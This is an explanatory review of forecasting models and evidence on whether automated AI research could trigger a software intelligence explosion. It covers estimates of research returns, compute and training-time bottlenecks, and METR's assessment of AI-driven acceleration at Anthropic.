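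Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of software for solving mathematical problems. Its middle estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of these results was statistically significant. For each field, it measured progress only by an average growth rate over several years, and effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess, where it could follow effort and progress over time.

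These estimates are higher than those for the US economy as a whole. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the analysis.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automating AI research could cause a software intelligence explosion. They relied on Epoch AI's software estimates, which were mostly above 1 but came largely from a few averages.

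Later that year, Ho and Whitfill added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted published papers in image recognition, reinforcement learning and language processing, and compared the growth in papers with estimates of how fast efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, both included values below 1.

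Papers are a poor measure of research effort. The transformer relies on residual connections, an idea that came largely from image recognition, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that improved language models. Counting every paper on image recognition would include much irrelevant work. A count of papers also doesn't directly include the staff who train models at AI companies.

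To get around this, Ho and Whitfill also tried using OpenAI's own resources from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, its compute spending grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year, its staff at 0.85, and the efficiency of language models at 1.1, or about threefold a year. They estimated that compute made up about 67% of research spending. Using the spending shares as weights gives:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

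The method based on an actual AI company puts r almost exactly at the threshold, but the result is very sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, r would be 1.6. If it grew 2.1-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, r would be 0.64. Whether the model predicts an explosion therefore depends on how fast past progress was, which is disputed.

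Other errors could make the estimates of r too low or too high. OpenAI's figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r. Most estimates also ignore progress in post-training and tools. But if some of the measured gains depended on growing training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, r would be lower once compute growth slowed. Ho and Whitfill also note that a shortage of compute for experiments could cut all their estimates by about two-thirds, to below 1.

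We can't tell from the evidence whether r is above or below 1. The evidence suggests that r is much higher for AI software than for the economy as a whole, and high enough that a software intelligence explosion is a reasonable concern. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data. They propose experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover.

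### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right and nothing else got in the way. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by:

2^(1.40 − 1.01) = 2^0.39 = 1.31

Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires:

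log₂(10) / 0.39 = 8.5 doublings

Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

About a year and a half after full automation, software would therefore be improving ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

The answer changes a lot with the inputs. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. With the 8.4-month doubling time that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, the same calculation gives 32 months.

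The value of λ is a bigger problem. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so researchers would have to help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Jones's model assumes that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill call earlier estimates above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β individually with much accuracy, but hope that the ratio r is still about right.

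But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β as well as the ratio r. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is 0.43 and the difference falls from 0.39 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in pace then takes 37 months instead of 17. Software efficiency would have to double 20 times instead of 8.5, an improvement of about a millionfold instead of about 370-fold. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much on the same chips.

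The 17-month estimate could also be too long. The calculation starts from today's pace, which a few thousand people at each leading company help to set. If millions of equally good AI researchers joined them, progress would presumably speed up at once. Taken literally, the model implies that a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress about 63 times as fast, even with λ at only 0.6. That is hard to believe, and it illustrates Ho and Whitfill's warning about the model. Jones designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research field that grew a thousandfold.

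The tenfold figure also covers only software. AI companies now also improve their models by using more training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, software accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If software improved ten times as fast and compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow about five times as fast as it does today.

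Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This is less extreme than Chan and colleagues' calculation, in which the pace keeps rising as long as r stays above 1. Models would still improve in one year by about as much as they did between GPT-4 and the agents of 2026.

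### Why the time around the loop matters

If the calculation continues past 17 months, it produces an absurd result. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks, and each later one takes less time than the one before. Infinitely many further doublings fit into less than two more months, so the software becomes infinitely efficient about 19 months after full automation. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, and the calculation eventually reaches one for any r above 1.

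Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. Researchers generally assume that the equation stops applying before the singularity, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until the food runs out. But the equation may give wrong forecasts long before that point, because it treats research as a continuous process in which every tiny improvement in the software immediately produces more AI researchers, who immediately produce further improvements.

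Real feedback happens in steps because each trip around the loop takes time. Ord calls this the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. If a microphone is 30 meters from its own speaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. AI researchers have to design, train and test a new model before they can use it in their work, and Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more.

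If generation time can't fall below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, because only a limited number of generations fit between any two dates, and each can improve the software by only a finite amount, however large. Even if each generation squared the efficiency of the last, the software would still have a finite efficiency on every date.

Growth without limit in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink toward zero, and to do so fast enough. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the one before:

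1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2 years

Infinitely many generations fit into two years. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... = ∞

There is then no date by which infinitely many generations have happened, and no singularity.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a version of the halving case in 1985. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI did the work of making computers faster, the first doubling would take two years, but AI running on the faster computers would need only one year for the next, then six months, then three. Speeds would become infinite after four years. The scenario assumes that no step in chip-making, such as building a factory, takes a fixed amount of time.

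Whether there is a singularity therefore depends on how quickly the time per generation shrinks, and hardly at all on how much each generation improves. No amount of improvement per generation will produce a singularity unless that time shrinks fast enough, and if it does, adding the same fixed amount of capability each time is enough.

Replacing AI researchers in generations, rather than improving them continuously, slows progress well before the continuous model reaches infinity. If the numbers in Chan and colleagues' calculation stay the same but each generation works for three months before a better one replaces it, the software takes about 27 months, instead of 17, to become 370 times as efficient. At 19 months, when the continuous model reaches infinity, the software is only about 20 times as efficient as at the start. Growth still accelerates, because each generation improves the software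 by a larger percentage than the last.

Ord thinks growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity should be the default expectation. In the continuous model, such growth occurs only in the rare case where the rate of progress rises slightly faster than in proportion to A. Once the model includes the time each generation takes, it occurs whenever progress per generation rises faster than in proportion to A and the generation time has a minimum.

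The doubling time can be misleading. It combines how long a generation takes with how much it achieves, so it can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than any exponential but would never reach infinity, even though a growth rate that keeps rising looks like the approach to a singularity on the standard model.

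### How short a generation could become

AI companies could shorten the loop by training more efficiently, so that an equally good model takes less time to train, or by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, without waiting for a new pre-training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach could go, and they have no direct evidence about how much slow processes such as training would hold progress back.

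The shortest loops probably can't sustain an explosion by themselves. An agent could redesign its own supporting software every few seconds, but if the model underneath never changed, it would soon run out of useful changes. Retraining the model removes that limit but takes much longer. Ord expects every loop to take some minimum time, even after AI has made it much faster.

He describes how an intelligence explosion might then unfold if each generation improves on the last by a constant proportion. At first, progress is exponential at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, it levels off as the software approaches some limit, which might come from the design of neural networks, the available data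 or the chips.

In this account, progress accelerates only while generations are getting shorter, so the acceleration is temporary, but it could still be enormous. If the generation time fell from six months to two weeks, with the same improvement per generation, progress would be 13 times as fast. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

A forecaster therefore needs more than an estimate of r to judge whether an explosion is coming. A measured value above 1 is some evidence that one is, but it covers only the range of efficiency that researchers have observed, and r could rise or fall beyond that range. People inside an AI company can more easily observe how long each generation takes and how much shorter it could get. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for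 pre-training and reinforcement learning.

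## What could hold the feedback loop back

If r is above 1, the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, but the feedback loop could still stall for other reasons. Chan and colleagues name three: research needs compute and data, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take months no matter how many researchers there are.

Data is probably the smallest of these problems for AI research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it. It considers the objection that companies would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. AI research needs fewer recordings than most jobs because agents can produce data by running experiments, though those experiments take compute.

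### Compute for experiments

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training a model and checking whether it improves. The estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers leaves no chips for these experiments. Suppose OpenAI ran 10 million and kept the other half of its compute, about 850,000 H100 equivalents, for experiments. Each AI researcher would get one H100 for about two hours a day. At that rate, one would need almost four years to repeat GPT-2's original training run. If a few thousand human researchers shared the same chips, each would have hundreds.

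AI researchers could pool their chips, but most of them would then have no experiments to run. They would have to think more and experiment less, by choosing tests more carefully, learning more from old results and catching bugs before a run starts.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. When compute is fixed, extra labor keeps raising output if σ is 1 or more, but output hits a ceiling if σ is below 1.

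Suppose labor and compute start out equally important, and a company multiplies its research labor by 100 without adding chips. If σ is 0.5, research output rises by a factor of:

1 / (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1) = 1.98

Even infinitely many researchers would only double the output. Other values of σ give very different results:

| How well labor replaces compute | σ | Output with 100× the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
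|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 2.58 | 35× | No ceiling |
| Moderately | 1 | 10× | No ceiling |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 2× | 2× |
| Not at all | 0 | 1× | 1× |

In a discussion of *The AI explosion might never happen*, an OpenAI employee guessed that colleagues working 100 times faster would make progress about 10 times as fast, which matches the second row. The gain also depends on the starting shares. In that row, it falls to 4.6× if labor has a weight of 33%, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of labor's share of OpenAI's research spending.

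Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. The estimate that counts all research compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, as Tadepalli reports. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher when compute becomes half as expensive relative to salaries. If labor and compute replace each other that easily, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

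Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, and counted how many experiments of that size a company could afford. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is effectively zero. Experiments at that scale had become much more expensive relative to salaries, but companies hadn't replaced them with extra staff. Under this assumption, millions of AI researchers would add almost nothing without more chips.

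Better algorithms alone don't guarantee that a company can run more useful tests. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, uses 10 for its largest training run and needs 0.1 for a useful test, so it can run 900 tests. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same test takes 0.05 units, and the company can run 1,800. But the same 10 units now train a better model, and if a useful test has to use 1% as much compute as the largest run, it still takes 0.1 units and the company can still run only 900.

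So the answer depends on how well small experiments predict what works at full scale. Kaplan's scaling laws successfully used small models to make such predictions. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so one small test would have underestimated it, though a series of small tests at different sizes could have revealed the trend.

AI companies probably have the data to settle whether experiments must grow in proportion to models. For each method they adopted, they could compare the gain they predicted from small runs with the gain they got in the full-sized model. If tests at a thousandth of full scale predicted the gains well, and kept doing so as models grew, experiments wouldn't have to grow in proportion. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running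 AI systems that do research. Researchers can't fully separate cause from effect using observed spending, so the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose would help too.

Some research needs few experiments. For example, an agent that rewrites a calculation to run faster on the same chip can check the answer and time it in seconds. Improvements like this could continue through a chip shortage, but the chip's maximum speed limits how far they can go.

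### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people moved to the remaining 10%, which they still had to do themselves. Research would go ten times as fast, and making AI faster would not speed it up further.

Tadepalli built this problem into a model of AI research. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. "Capability" is the share of tasks AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does on them per unit of compute.

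Human-only tasks put a ceiling on research output, however much AI labor a company has. Compared with the output of the human staff alone, the ceiling is:

(1 / human-only share)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of economic growth, because nobody has estimated it for AI research. It makes an enormous difference:

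| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 134,000× |

An explosion in this model needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

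### How close the estimates are to the threshold

Tadepalli gives each condition its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, in continuously compounded terms:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates, with half the weight on how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score is falling. It means efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, while staff grows 2.4-fold.

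Capability returns measure how fast the ceiling on research output rises. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year:

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The 0.46 is the share of horizon growth that came from software rather than more training compute. Tadepalli estimated the 1.31, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, from 96 METR tasks with measured human times. At that value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. The 0.39 is 1 − σ.

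The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns, so either could be too low. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
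| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

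An "explosion" here means self-sustaining acceleration, which may be much milder than years of progress in months. If efficiency returns stayed at 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would take at best about 4% less time than the last. Progress would become ten times faster only after about 50 doublings, a more than quadrillionfold improvement on the same chips, whereas Chan and colleagues' calculation needed 8.5 doublings. Many of the simulations just above the threshold would therefore never produce the kind of explosion they describe.

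### What Tadepalli's model leaves out

**Compute for experiments** is missing from Tadepalli's model, where compute only runs AI researchers. If we count experimental compute as a research input, using Ho and Whitfill's figures, inputs have grown at 1.15 a year rather than 0.86, and efficiency returns fall to 0.80, below the threshold.

**Better-than-human judgment** could instead strengthen the feedback loop. The model treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as more efficient at that task. If such judgment led to discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers would make, the model would underestimate the acceleration. The model also assumes that some human-only work always remains, so it can't describe fully automated research.

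**The difficulty of long research projects** is mostly extrapolated from shorter tasks. None of the 96 tasks took people longer than 18.5 hours, and only 15 took more than four. If Tadepalli fits the curve to tasks longer than one hour instead of four, the 1.31 falls to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. In the model, length is also the only thing that makes a task hard to automate, an assumption that suits debugging better than deciding what to study.

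Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. Building a leading model also takes deep intuition and an organization that can coordinate many parts, and Lambert expects losses there as companies add agents. Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work somewhat support this, but they covered 2026 models, and an intelligence explosion would depend on later ones.

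Fast automation could also overcome these obstacles. Chan and colleagues cite Davidson and three economists, who found that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause explosive growth even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which AI research tasks will remain hard, or how much they will matter.

### Training runs and other waits

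Suppose each new model takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI makes the research 100 times faster, the research takes about a day, but training still takes three months, so new models arrive only about twice as often.

Training doesn't have to take three months, though. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start now and train for longer, or wait for better methods and train for less time. If effective compute for a fixed length of run grows at a continuous rate g, the best length is:

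T = 1 / g

If efficiency grows sixfold a year and compute fivefold, g is 1.79 + 1.61 = 3.4, and the best length for a training run is about 3.5 months. This is close to the three months or more that leading companies now spend on one. If software then improved ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, g would be 17.9 and the best length would be about 20 days.

Faster research would therefore make long training runs a poor choice. Shorter runs would use less raw compute, but better algorithms would more than make up for it. This suggests that training runs would slow the feedback loop less than it first seems, though Ord is still right that a singularity requires the whole loop to take less and less time, with no minimum.

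Reinforcement learning on long projects may be harder to shorten. Patel (2026) estimates in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI already works about ten times as fast as people. At that speed, a project that takes a person a month takes an agent about 17 hours. If training needed 1,000 rounds of such projects, each starting from what the model learned in the last, it would take almost two years. Running more attempts at once would give each round more data but wouldn't shorten it. Companies could avoid much of this wait if skills learned on shorter tasks carried over to longer ones, but it isn't clear how far they do.

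### Naam's case for a weak loop

Technology writer Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has.

The calculation draws on the model by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) explains that this model breaks the feedback into separate effects and uses them to estimate its overall strength. For example, suppose a 10% gain in AI capability raises research output by 3%, and a 10% rise in research output eventually raises capability by 5%. The strength of the loop is:

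0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Naam's claim implies that the feedback loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, but the loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. At a strength of 0.15, a 10% gain in capability leads to a further gain of 1.5%, then one of about 0.2%, and the effect dies out.

Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarizes the evidence behind this claim. In OpenAI's own data, AI automates only short pieces of research. Keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam expects each further gain in AI capability to speed up research by less than the last, and he saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

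The growing need for resources is weaker evidence than it sounds. We should expect effort to rise exponentially whether r is above or below 1. Even if r were 1.5, human researchers would have to increase their effort by 59% a year to double efficiency every year. The same applies to the finding by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last.

Data from inside companies provide a stronger argument. In November, Naam compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap was widening. This matters because a constant gap would only delay the trend.

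### Why Naam and Tadepalli disagree

Tadepalli's efficiency returns are 5 to 10 times as high as the loop strength Naam's claim implies. Changing one assumption at a time in Tadepalli's calculation shows which of them could account for a gap that large:

| Changed assumption | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Experimental compute counts as a research input | 0.80 | 2.6 |
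| Extra work on one task can't make up for another (σ = 0) | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Time horizons double every 15 months | 1.07 | 1.0 |
| Only efficiency gains that appear at every scale count | 0.10 | 3.45 |

Only the last change, which is based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most past efficiency gains grew with training compute, brings either number into Naam's range. If such gains stop when compute stops growing, software alone can't sustain an explosion. Time horizons in real work would have to take more than 15 months to double to bring capability returns below 1, so slower growth in those horizons matters less than Naam's charts might suggest.

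The two results may also describe different stages of automation. If AI contributes only a tenth to a fifth of research output, improving it has a correspondingly small effect on research, so a loop that would have a strength of about 1 under full automation has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Naam's estimate could then be right for 2026 but wrong for later stages. To conclude that even fully automated research wouldn't cause an explosion, Naam has to assume the feedback stays weak as AI takes over more of the work.

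METR's summary doesn't support such a firm conclusion. It describes the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the model. It lists many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but a substantial acceleration still can't be ruled out. Naam also recognizes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that his own forecast could too.

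### Evidence since September

Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating has held up worst. In November, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and guessed that AI caused most of the change. This shows at most that AI can speed up research. It doesn't refute the claim that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a loop with a strength below 1 can still produce a large one-time speedup.

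Anthropic's disclosure in December that some of its leading models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations is more relevant to the assumption about scale. It would be surprising if better algorithms helped only when training runs grew. But Anthropic's total compute was still growing quickly, and some of it went to experiments, so the disclosure doesn't show that a company could make the same progress with a fixed number of chips.

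Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research would then produce superintelligence by 2030. Patel bases this on progress in mathematics, where AI struggled to add four-digit numbers in 2023 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because it also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and because AI can check the results and practice thousands of times.

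The comparison with mathematics works well for writing and speeding up code. It works less well for finding a better way to train the largest models, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while the only sure test of a training method may be a full-sized run. Patel's argument still works if small experiments predict the results of full-sized runs well. Otherwise, AI could produce promising ideas much faster than companies could afford to test them.

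## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

Whether AI already speeds up AI research depends on what happens inside a few companies, which also hold most of the evidence. Their figures show a large change in how researchers work. Several steps lie between that change and faster AI progress, and the effect shrinks at each one.

### What the companies report

Claude wrote less than a tenth of the code added to Anthropic's codebase before the company began testing its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote over 80%, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Anthropic's research institute. In a securities filing that Infobae covered in October 2026, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90%.

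These figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided what to build. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. They may have given Claude too much credit, since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work.

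Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* gives other examples. On a fixed test of making code run faster, Claude's speedup rose from roughly 3-fold to 52-fold within a year. In an AI safety project, Claude agents designed and ran their own experiments and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Anthropic also compared what its models and people chose to do next in real research projects, and the models' choice was better 64% of the time.

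The 64% figure matters most because many skeptics expect research judgment to be the last skill AI learns. But Anthropic chose the examples, and it still relies on people to pick the problems, decide which results to trust and abandon dead ends. The company writes that "we are not there yet" on AI that builds its own successor.

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI is now building its own successor* that, in a single week of September, two leading AI companies disclosed how much AI contributes to their research. OpenAI has published data on how heavily its researchers use AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) estimates from the company's graph that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. That is nearly $2 million per working year. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI a tenth of the list price, dprkay thinks the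 company can afford only a few more doublings.

Token spending measures what goes into research, though, and OpenAI could double it without doubling what comes out.

### From lines of code to research progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to infer AI's labor uplift from this increase. A labor uplift of 3 means AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything, including thinking and talking, three times as fast.

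Researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, Kwa assumes, and AI doesn't help with the other half. If the two kinds of work are equally important, then in the simplest economic model:

labor uplift = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.8

With eight times as much code, researchers become not quite three times as productive, because they still have to choose experiments and interpret the results.

The answer hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so each hour of coding must have become far more productive to yield eight times the code. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. Kwa's equations give:

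| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

A bigger problem is that each line of code may contribute less than it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic now uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, near the middle of that range, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and labor uplift falls to 2.1.

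People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's colleagues objected that if AI is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of the code left after adjusting for that has very little value, the real increase in code is only about 2.7-fold, which would imply a labor uplift of 1.6. Kwa's own central estimate of labor uplift is about 2.5, for coding agents alone.

Labor uplift in turn overstates the effect on research, because researchers also need compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which research progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a labor uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by:

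2.83^0.55 = 1.8

Better algorithms are also only one source of AI progress. If they normally supply half the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then overall progress speeds up by:

0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4

An eightfold rise in code therefore corresponds to 40% faster AI progress, or less if some of the code is wordy or useless. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the speedup from AI was "well short of" a doubling.

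The figures for the next quarter are harder to interpret. In the same securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa's formula would give a labor uplift of 6.7, more than double the previous quarter's figure. When code takes so little effort to produce, people probably start writing much more of it for small benefits, which makes line counts a weaker measure of research than they were when the increase was eightfold. It is also possible that AI did improve that much in three months.

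### What researchers say about their own speed

Anthropic has also surveyed its staff on how much AI speeds up their work. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong commenter wunan. The thread's author suspected the numbers were inflated. By spring 2026 the survey figure was about 4x, and in the fall some employees informally estimated about 12x.

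Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not publishing the exact question or how long people spent answering it. It also calls for Anthropic's leaders to give their own estimates of how much AI speeds up the work and explain their reasoning.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very unlikely.

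Even a well-designed survey would have trouble measuring how much AI speeds people up. METR (2026) notes in its own survey of AI users that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may also misjudge the value of a speedup they estimate correctly. A researcher who makes an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of ten hours has worked 60 times as fast, but might never have made the chart without AI. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey.

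### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from outside the companies is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data while preparing to go public. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free tokens.

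METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic also gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staffing and AI use, and its own forecasts for a future model. They did not get unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

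METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

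The confidence interval covers only random error under one method. When METR analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had hardly accelerated, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise is a correction and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort a scale that includes them and make 1.9 the better figure.

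METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

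The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company counts progress at that speed as "dramatically accelerated" if AI is a plausible cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

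### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

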